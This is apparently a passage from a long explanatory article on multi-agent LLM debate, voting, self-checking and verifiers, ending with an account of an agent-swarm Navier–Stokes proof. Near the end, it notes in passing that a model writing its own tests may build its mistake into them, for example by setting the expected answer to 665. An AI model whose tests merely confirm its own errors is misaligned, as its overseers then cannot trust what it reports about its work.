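| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
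| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. Those percentages compare the discussion column with the last column, where the "best member" changes from question to question. The teams trailed the best single model by a large margin only on MATH-500. On four other benchmarks they trailed it by two points or less, which is too small a difference to mean much with 100 questions.

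A plain vote did worse than the best model on all five, because weaker models could outvote the best one. Teams told which member was the expert on each question beat the best single model on four of the five. But Pappu and colleagues identified those experts using the correct answers, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

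## Whether debate adds anything to a vote

In the tests by Pappu and colleagues, teams that discussed a question scored higher than teams that only voted. Those teams combined models of unequal ability, so weak models could learn from strong ones. Copies of one model with the same prompt have no expert among them, but they do write different reasoning, and one copy might find its mistake by reading another's.

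Voting alone raises accuracy, so researchers isolate the effect of instances reading each other's answers by comparing the debate's result with a vote among the instances' first answers.

### Five instances with and without discussion

Choi and colleagues made this comparison on seven benchmarks, with five instances of one model. For the vote, each instance answered once. For the debate, every instance then read all five answers and revised its own, and did so again before the final vote. The debate therefore took fifteen calls and the vote five. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

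| Benchmark | One instance | Vote | Two-round debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
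| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

The vote's lead comes entirely from the two maths benchmarks. On the other five, the debate matched or beat the vote and averaged 70.3%, against the vote's 69.1%. The debate's leads are small (on formal logic, two questions out of 126), and they didn't carry over to a second model, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. With that model, the vote scored higher on five of the seven benchmarks and averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.3% for the debate and 62.0% for one instance. Longer debates reduced accuracy, and after five rounds Qwen's average was 70.5%, below that of a single instance.

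The arithmetic result is strange because a vote among the first answers was right 99% of the time, but individual instances averaged only 54.0% accuracy in the first debate round that Choi and colleagues report. An instance that copied the majority would have scored 99%. Bad arguments from peers seem unlikely to explain such low accuracy, since nearly every majority was right. A small model may perform poorly when its prompt is full of other instances' calculations.

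Two modified debates support this reading. In one, an instance kept its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the other, each instance adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Each change raised the two-round average to about 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote, which used a third as many calls.

Whether debate beats voting can depend on how researchers extract the answers. Choi and colleagues told each instance to finish with its answer in a fixed format, and voting beat debate by 94.0% to 88.7% when they tested Qwen on GSM8K. When they used the extraction method of Du and colleagues instead, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. The older method apparently marked many correct answers as wrong, and debate may have helped partly by making answers easier for a program to find. This could also explain some of the improvement that first drew attention to debate.

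Choi and colleagues also had Qwen instances debate summaries of news articles, a task that doesn't allow a vote. They compared the best summary in each round with a reference summary. One measure of overlap rose from 0.276 for the best single instance to 0.283 after three rounds, and another fell from 0.187 to 0.185. Overlap is a crude measure of a summary's quality, but there is no sign here that discussion improved the writing.

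### Why average accuracy can stay flat

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each instance has a weight for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. An instance with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one is right 60% of the time. After reading a round of answers, each instance adds 1 to an answer's weight for every instance that gave that answer, including itself.

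Let A be an instance's total weight and p the share on the right answer, which Choi and colleagues call its belief. Suppose it reads n answers from instances that all have the same belief p. On average, np of those answers are right, so its expected new belief is

(pA + np)/(A + n) = p.

With weights of (3, 2) and five answers, the average number of right answers is three. Adding three to one side and two to the other gives (6, 4), which is still 60%. An actual round can go better or worse than that:

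| Right answers among the five | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the probabilities, is exactly 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. It goes up and down, but the expected amount after the next bet is always the current amount.

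The theorem is about individual instances, but a pipeline returns the result of a vote. Before discussion, if five independent instances are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five have the same new belief, between 30% and 80%. Averaged over the six rows, their vote is right 66.7% of the time. The vote gets slightly worse on average, even though the individual instances do not, because the same lucky or unlucky set of answers has swayed all five.

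If the instances start at 40% accuracy, the same calculation shows discussion raising the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. In this model, discussion weakens the effect of voting, which lowers accuracy on questions where the instances lean toward the right answer and raises it where they lean toward a wrong one.

The theorem requires an instance's belief to equal the average belief of the instances it reads. That holds if all the instances start alike and read everyone's answers. It can fail if they are arranged in a ring and read only their neighbours' answers, though Choi and colleagues found little difference in practice. More importantly, the theorem assumes that a wrong answer with a bad argument influences an instance as much as a right answer with a good one. There is no reason to expect an instance that can't tell good arguments from bad ones to improve by reading both, so the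 theorem's conclusion depends mostly on this assumption.

The measured accuracy of individual instances was roughly flat across debate rounds on most benchmarks, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between the first and fifth rounds. The large gap in arithmetic between solo answers and the first debate round also seems inconsistent with the idea that debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged.

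### When correction outweighs conformity

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simpler way to predict whether a round of debate helps. Let c be the probability that an instance with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and d the probability that an instance with the right answer abandons it. If a share p of the instances start out right, the round gains (1 − p)c and loses pd. Accuracy rises only if

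p < c/(c + d).

Suppose that in one round of debate, 20% of the instances with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The share of correct instances then rises if it starts below a threshold of 0.2/0.3, or about 67%, and falls if it starts above that. A group that starts at 50% correct rises to 55%, while a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. If the two rates stay the same, further rounds move both groups towards 67%.

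A model that is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one can still lose accuracy by debating, if more than two-thirds of its initial answers were right. The martingale result, in which debate leaves expected accuracy unchanged, corresponds to instances switching answers in proportion to how many others disagree with them. The chance c of correcting a wrong answer is then proportional to the starting accuracy p, and the chance d of abandoning a right one is proportional to 1 − p, so the gains and losses cancel at every starting accuracy.

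In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) counted switches of this kind in debates among ten instances of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult word problems. Switches from wrong to right outnumbered the reverse by about 18 to 1. This ratio overstates how well the instances distinguished right answers from wrong ones, because only about 10% of first answers were right, leaving few to abandon. Roughly 10% of the instances that started wrong switched to the right answer, while 5% of those that started right switched to a wrong one. At those rates, debate would lower accuracy on an easy benchmark where more than about two thirds of first answers were right.

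### Making right answers count for more

Debate can raise the expected belief in the right answer, rather than leave it unchanged as in a martingale, if right answers have more influence than wrong ones. Confidence could give them that influence. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each instance attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer. They prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if instances weight answers by confidence and confident answers are more often right. In the earlier example, if each right answer adds 1.2 to the weights and each wrong one adds 0.8, one round raises the expected belief from 60% to 64.3%.

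Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to give accurate confidence scores and to use the scores of others. On GPQA, which they had left out of the training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.5% with a plain vote and 35.0% with the trained debate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 29.0% and 35.2%. Gains on other benchmarks were mostly smaller.

Confidence training may account for little of the gain. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to choose among answers without rewarding accurate confidence. Debates among these models scored 35.3% and 35.0% on GPQA, compared with 36.1% and 35.2% for equivalent debates with confidence training. In both versions, the researchers made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping the five with the most distinct results. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five from 79% to 91%. It also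 doubled the number of first answers the models had to generate.

Another approach is to train the model to criticise what it reads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a critique to the martingale model. After reading the answers, an instance distributes some further weight according to its own judgment of them. If it puts more of that weight on the right answer than its current belief would, its expected belief rises by

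δ/(A + C),

where δ is the excess weight on the right answer, A is the instance's total weight before the round and C is all the weight that the round adds. Suppose the instance with weights of (3, 2) reads five answers and then distributes 2 more units. A neutral critique would put 1.2 of them on the right answer. If it puts 1.6 there, δ is 0.4 and the expected belief rises by 0.4/12, or 3.3 percentage points. The total weight is then 12, so a critique of the same quality adds only 0.4/19, or 2.1 points, in the next round. Meanwhile the instances have read the same texts and make increasingly similar errors, which leaves the vote with less to correct. Liu and colleagues expect accuracy to rise at first and then fall, and it did so on three of their four benchmarks.

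Liu and colleagues' training method samples several solutions to a maths problem and picks one with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model reads both and earns a reward if its next answer is right. It also earns rewards for solving problems alone. The researchers then compared one round of debate among five instances with a vote among the same instances' first answers, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

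| Qwen3-8B-Base after | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on solving problems alone | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Training on debates as well | 56.7% | 61.6% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn to benefit from reading the work of its own copies. The vote and the debate in each row use the same weights, so better problem-solving can't explain the gap between them. The gain was smaller for a model half the size (3.5 points) and for an older one with 3 billion weights (1.7 points).

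The debate used ten calls and the vote only five. A vote among ten samples would have been the natural comparison, and might have closed some of the gap. On all three benchmarks where Liu and colleagues tested it, a vote among 32 samples from the debate-trained model beat that model's own debate, for example by 43.4% to 37.9% on one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

### What untrained models can recover

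Some models may judge competing answers well enough without special training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split the questions in a benchmark into three groups: those where the initial vote is right, those where at least one instance has the right answer but the vote misses it, and those where no instance has it. Debate can recover answers in the second group, find new ones in the third and ruin some in the first:

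gain over the vote = H × R + N × I − V × L.

Before debate, the right answer is outvoted on a share H of questions, absent on a share N and already winning on a share V. Debate recovers the right answer at rate R in the first case, finds it at rate I in the second and loses it at rate L in the third. For example, a vote might get 70 out of 100 questions right, with the right answer outvoted on 12 and absent on the other 18. A debate that then recovers 6 right answers, finds 1 and loses 4 would raise the score by 3 points. On an easier benchmark, a debate that recovers the same 6 could easily lose more than it gains, because more of the vote's answers are already right and can be overturned.

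Zhao and colleagues compared debates among four instances with votes among 20 samples. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with voting, and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct averaged 60.1% and 58.2%. Debate's lead with Qwen comes mostly from one subject, moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and voting 30% on 60 questions. Without that subject, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

They also tested directly whether the content of a peer's reasoning matters. They took correct and incorrect reasoning of equal length, removed every statement of the answer, and showed it to an instance. The odds in favour of the right answer were typically between 7 and more than 200 times higher after correct reasoning than after incorrect reasoning, depending on the model and benchmark.

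Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models can use reasoning in a way that is sensitive to the truth. Peer content clearly matters, but a model that accepted everything it read would produce the same gap, because it would follow right reasoning towards the right answer and wrong reasoning away from it. Models would show judgment if right reasoning persuaded them more strongly than wrong reasoning did. In another of their tests, three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%, but a model that accepted everything would respond to those too.

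Theorists disagree about debate for much the same reason. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) compare the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, under which debate can beat a vote if at least one first answer fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. In Hu's model, instances update on how well each answer fits each possible explanation, so one good answer can outweigh several poor ones, whereas in the martingale model they only count answers. Both theorems can be correct, and which one applies depends on how well a given model judges the answers it reads. Yoa and colleagues conclude that a pipeline should start with one instance and consult others only when its token probabilities suggest that it is unsure. This would at least avoid most cases in which debate leads a confident and correct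 instance to change its answer.

### Placebo debates

A debate also gives each instance a second look at the question, which might help whatever its peers wrote. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with two placebos. In one, each instance received its own earlier response, presented as if it came from a teammate. In the other, it received responses to unrelated questions. The prompts were otherwise the same as in a real debate. These are the results of final votes among 30 instances of Qwen2.5-7B:

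| Benchmark | First answers | After rereading own answer | After reading peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 55.5% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM-Hard | 10.0% | 28.2% | 26.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.8% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

Reading peers' answers was no better than rereading one's own. The differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error, and a statistical test ruled out a gap of more than five points in either direction. Most of the apparent benefit of debate in this experiment therefore came from answering again.

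The 18-point gain on GSM-Hard was probably due more to the prompt than to any general benefit of answering again. The instances had to state their final answer before their reasoning, so on a word problem they had to guess before calculating. The second round was their first chance to answer with some working already written out. A model that reasons before its first answer would have less to gain from another try. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, rereading added only 3.2 and 1.5 points.

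The placebo made of unrelated answers gives weaker support. Bertalanič and Fortuna compare it with rereading mainly by how varied the final answers were, measured as an effective number of different answers, which is 1 when all the instances agree. On GSM-Hard, the two placebos gave nearly the same number, 6.4 for unrelated answers and 6.1 for rereading. On GPQA, unrelated answers produced noticeably more variety (1.8 compared with 1.3), so the two placebos weren't interchangeable there.

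These results are compatible with the finding that peer reasoning can change an instance's answer, since peers may persuade some instances to correct mistakes and others to make them, with little net effect. Zhao and colleagues did find a net gain in one further experiment, using copies whose weights they had altered slightly at random. A final judging step scored 76.5% when applied to the first answers and 78.5% when applied after three rounds of debate. But they didn't include a condition in which instances reread their own answers, so the two extra points could come from the peers or from the chance to reconsider. That condition would also be useful in the experiments with trained debaters, whose training rewards the kind of second look that might help without peers.

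### Agreement on wrong answers

Estornell and Liu warned in 2024 that when models start a debate with similar answers, they quickly settle on the answer most of them gave at the start. If that answer is a misconception the models learned in training, debate will spread it. Zhu and colleagues cite this result as a reason to start debates from varied answers.

Later measurements fit the warning. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the effective number of answers from 30 instances on GSM-Hard was only 1.8 after debate, compared with 6.1 when the instances reread their own work. All 30 gave the same wrong answer for 26% of the questions after debate and 3% after rereading. On GPQA, the figures were 48% and 35%. Accuracy was almost the same in both conditions, so debate mainly made the group unanimous more often when it was wrong. This matters if a developer uses agreement as a sign that an answer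 is safe.

Convergence also eliminates right answers that a better judge could have picked out. In one set of debates by Zhao and colleagues, again among copies of Qwen3-4B with slightly altered weights, at least one of four instances started with the right answer on 84.0% of the questions, and the initial vote was right on 72.3%. After five rounds, the vote was right on 76.3%, but the share of questions on which any instance still had the right answer had fallen to 76.3% too. Debate had improved the vote by about a third of what a perfect judge could have gained from the first answers. A pipeline that saves those answers could still return to them.

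### Reasoning that drifts from the evidence

Debate can also weaken the reasons given for an answer without a matching drop in accuracy. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Shin (2026) tested debates about whether supplied evidence supports a factual claim. Shin split each response into separate statements and scored how well the evidence supported them. In one debate format, accuracy stayed at 88% of its level without debate, but the support score fell by 43%. In a version that ended in a majority vote, the support score fell to 1.7% of its original level.

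The second figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because a vote returns a verdict with little reasoning to score. The first is more worrying for anyone who wants to read the explanation as well as the answer. Supplying the evidence again during the discussion restored the score to 98% of its level without debate, so the decline can be avoided, but even that format didn't improve on the explanations given without debate. Human raters barely agreed with one another about how faithful the responses were, so the score is hard to check against human judgment.

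Shin explains the decline with the data processing inequality. If each round depends only on the text of the previous round, information about the original evidence can't increase from one round to the next. That condition doesn't hold for the usual debate, because each round includes the question again, with any evidence it contains. A full transcript also can't lose information as it grows, because each new round is added to the earlier ones. The inequality does apply if the pipeline keeps only the latest answers, but even then the amount of information could stay the same. In a debate that keeps the evidence, a lower support score means the instances are using the evidence less well or writing less about it.

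### Stronger models

Most of these experiments used small open models from 2024 and 2025. Choi and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 94.3% on GSM8K with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate. With three instances of GPT-4, a vote and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on each of four benchmarks. Debate no longer lowered maths accuracy as much as it had with the smaller Qwen model, but it still had no clear advantage over a vote.

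Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested some newer models. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 87.2% alone on MMLU-Hard, and after five instances debated, the effective number of answers was 1.02. Instances of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, also converged strongly in debate. They tested the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro only on its own because they assumed its copies would agree too often for debate to matter.

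That assumption is reasonable for benchmarks that a model has nearly mastered, but less so for problems near the limit of its ability. Zhu and colleagues found that first answers varied more on harder benchmarks and that debate tended to help more there. On FrontierMath, repeated runs of GPT-5 solved many problems that a single run missed, which suggests that some copies will often have a right answer when others don't. Experiments on 7-billion-weight models can't settle whether the strongest models of late 2026 could recognise those answers by reading each other's work.

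## Checking answers with the same model and with outside tests

Even when some copies of a model find the right answer, a pipeline has to pick it out from the wrong ones. A vote returns the most common answer, which may be wrong. The pipeline can instead check each answer separately and return one that passes.

Using the same model to check its answers works best when checking is easier than answering, as it is with factoring. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take an hour, but checking a finished one takes a minute or two. Checking a fact is not much easier than recalling it if the model has no search tool. To confirm the year of a shipwreck, for example, the model needs much the same knowledge as it would need to supply the year.

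### How good a checker has to be

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of samples. The chance that at least one of 100 independent samples is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, but a sample picked at random is still right only 5% of the time. Using a perfect checker to pick the answer, one that accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, would raise that to 99.4%.

Now suppose the checker also accepts 10% of wrong answers. On average, the 100 samples include 5 right answers, all of which pass, and 95 wrong ones, of which 9.5 pass. An answer that passes is therefore right with probability 5/14.5, or 34.5%. Drawing 10,000 samples wouldn't raise this probability, because the expected ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass would stay the same.

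In general, if a model is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, an accepted answer is right with probability

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between this figure and p the *verifier gain*. They had 12 models check one another's answers and their own, in all 144 combinations, with up to ten attempts per problem. The formula predicted the improvement well, and more accurately as the number of attempts grew.

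Real checkers make both kinds of error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one language model, checking solutions to the competition problems in MATH-500, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score maths solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. This is what those rates would mean for the problem that a model solves 5% of the time, with 100 samples:

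| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 99.4% |
| Accepts one wrong answer in ten | 100% | 10% | 34.5% |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 83.8% | 33.6% | 11.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 61% |

AceMath would be much more useful here, even though it rejects far more right answers than the language model does. With 100 samples, the pipeline can lose some right answers and still succeed, but each wrong answer that passes makes the few right ones harder to pick out. The 2.0% figure may be optimistic because the wrong answers in that test were deliberately corrupted solutions, which could be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

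### Early failures of self-correction

The simplest way to check an answer is to have the model that wrote it review it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems seems to have led it to choose them.

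Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Guessing alone would produce part of that rise, because each new attempt at a multiple-choice question is another chance to pick the right option, and the model stops revising once its answer matches the key.

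Another reported gain from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but the instructions for revising described the task more fully than the original prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after self-correction.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably judge their own reasoning. The threshold for debate applies here too. A model that starts with 95.5% of its answers right has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, so even fairly good judgement can lower its score.

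### Judging better than writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured whether models judge answers better than they write them in *Mind the Gap*. They sampled 128 answers per question, had the same model score each one, and kept those with good scores. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. When the model only accepts or rejects each answer, the gap is the same as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain.

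On trivia questions, filtering answers with the model's own checks raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for every size of Qwen-2 model. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the 72-billion-weight version's accuracy by 17 points, from 8.8% to about 26%. The three smaller versions gained almost nothing, apparently because they couldn't check a Sudoku grid correctly, which is a fairly simple task.

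Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models had accepted. The gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds. Single answers improved, but coverage over many samples fell, possibly because the models rejected right answers that they rarely gave.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reached a seemingly different conclusion about factual questions. The researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could supply it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For these, the gap between recognising and supplying a fact depended on how much had been written about the events.

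The two findings are compatible because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers for the models to judge, while Song's models judged only their own answers. A model that would recognise the correct share price but never generates it gains nothing from filtering its own samples. It could still help filter answers from another source.

### Sharpening

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) examine how a model could improve by judging its own work if copies of it can't add information. They accept the data processing inequality, and argue that self-improvement makes knowledge the model already has easier to get at, which makes it "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". They call the process *sharpening* because it shifts the model's probability towards the responses it rates highly.

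The simplest rating is the probability that the model gives to a whole response. Always picking the most likely next token may not produce the most likely response. Suppose a model begins the treasure chest problem with the emeralds 60% of the time and then splits evenly among four ways of continuing, so each full solution has a probability of 15%. It begins with the rubies the other 40% of the time and then continues in one particular way 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely opening therefore leads to a solution with a probability of 15% instead of the one with 36%.

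Finding a model's most probable response can take an infeasible amount of searching, but calculating the probability of a given response is easy. A pipeline can therefore sample many responses and keep the most probable one. Huang, Block and colleagues tried this with 50 samples on six tasks and seven models, and it often worked better than picking the most likely token at each step. They also trained some models on the selected responses, which improved the models' later answers, so a single call can then provide some of the improvement that previously took 50.

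For sharpening to work, the model must give good responses enough probability for them to appear in the samples, though the researchers show that a method with deliberate exploration can relax this condition. The responses the model rates highly must also tend to be right. If the solution it rates highest for the chest problem ends in 665, sharpening will make it return 665 more often.

### Self-checking in newer models

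Models that reason at length often check their work without being asked. Lu and colleagues searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models, 73% from the DeepSeek models, and only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. A phrase search is a crude measure, since a model can write "let me check" and then check nothing, but the difference is large. The models that already checked themselves gained almost nothing from a separate self-check.

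Across all the models, gains were smallest when the same model checked the answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Gains were also larger on maths and logic problems than on questions that mainly required knowledge.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on satisfiability puzzles, where the solver must find true and false values that meet a list of conditions. Solving such a puzzle can be very hard, but checking a solution only requires going through the list. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test.

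| Model | Puzzles, first answer | Puzzles, revised | Exam, first answer | Exam, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on puzzles, 2.5 on exam) | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

So the claim in the 2023 paper's title no longer holds as a general rule, though the paper's explanation still fits. On the puzzles, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 35% right at first, then abandoned more than a third of those right answers. It also corrected nearly as many wrong answers, so its score barely changed.

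Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt or with longer thinking. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra computation, as it did when debaters improved by rereading their own answers. Extra computation seems less likely to explain the improvement on the puzzles, where the models kept nearly all their right answers and changed mostly wrong ones.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

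If the checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers is making random slips, checking each answer twice would let only 1% of wrong answers through and raise the pipeline's accuracy from 34.5% to 84%. A third check would raise it to about 98%.

But suppose the checker accepts one particular mistake every time, and that mistake makes up 10% of the wrong answers. The first check gives the same 34.5%, and further checks change nothing, because the same answers pass again. A vote among the accepted answers would make things worse, since the mistake would typically get nine or ten votes and the right answer five.

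This danger arises when the checker has the same weights as the generator. An instance might check the answer 665 by working through the chest problem again. If the weights make it likely to double the diamonds instead of the rubies, it will probably get 665 again and approve the answer. The same error then produces both the answer and the approval, so the approval only looks like independent confirmation.

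Lu and colleagues found that a checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions more closely resembled the solver's. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model's remaining errors are subtler and harder for any checker to catch. But stronger models were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families, which suggests that similarity also matters.

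Davidson and colleagues describe a related failure in models they had trained on a changed fact. The models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. A model like this, used as a checker, would approve an out-of-date answer from another instance. Using a different model as the checker reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, since the models in a panel of judges also make many of the same errors.

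### What an outside test adds

Let Y now be whether a particular answer is right, C the shared weights and prompt, and V a checker's verdict. If the checker is another instance with the same evidence, its verdict, like any other message between copies, adds no information about Y beyond what C provides, so I(Y;V|C) = 0.

A test can depend on something outside C. Suppose an instance writes a program to collect ruby prices from an auction website. Whether the program works depends on the site's layout today, which neither the weights nor the prompt can determine. Running the program shows whether it works, so I(Y;V|C) is greater than zero. If the program had a 5% chance of working, the uncertainty before the test was 0.286 bits. A perfect test removes all of it, and a test that passes 10% of faulty programs removes about 0.15 bits. For fair comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts calls to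 tools and verifiers as a separate resource.

A proof checker can give a model usable information that the model couldn't reliably have worked out by itself. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Strictly speaking, its verdict isn't new information, because an ideal reader could derive it from the proof and the rules. But a real model can miss a gap in a long proof that Lean would catch. Lean's rules also don't come from the model's training text, so its checks don't repeat the model's misconceptions.

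In many software tests, part of the result follows from code the model has read, and part depends on other files, library versions or the machine running the test.

An outside test shows only that an answer meets the conditions it checks. A program can pass every test in a project and still fail on a case that nobody included. If the model writes the test, it may repeat its mistake there, for example by setting the expected number of gems in the chest to 665. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that, with Lean, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

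A single instance can run tests too, but drawing more samples produces more candidates to test, as with the bug fixes on SWE-bench Lite.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent result from a large group of instances is a proof that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. It shows that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether this can happen is the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force reaches unbounded speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

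OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that worked on different versions of the problem, some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. The agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

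A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, OpenAI representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

The proof is strong evidence against the idea that combined instances can only repeat what is already known, because nobody had published a proof before. It doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the agents derived the theorem from equations and mathematical axioms that already implied it. Lean checked the proof at the end, so during the search the agents presumably had to tell good ideas from bad ones by using their own judgement and running code.

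The agents also weren't limited to what one version of the model knew, because OpenAI replaced it with a further-trained version during the run and the agents could read published mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities from infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions but hadn't managed to keep the outside force smooth.

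There is also a dispute over unpublished work. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a breakdown result for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the same unusual approach after hearing of their progress. He had also put drafts into Codex, and says OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether the model had trained on them. He says he isn't accusing anyone and has called for an independent investigation.

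OpenAI agrees that a rumour about the pair's work prompted its effort, and recognises their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says the proofs differ significantly. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out. Live Science reports that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, considers Buckmaster's concern plausible because researchers now enter so much unpublished work into commercial AI tools.

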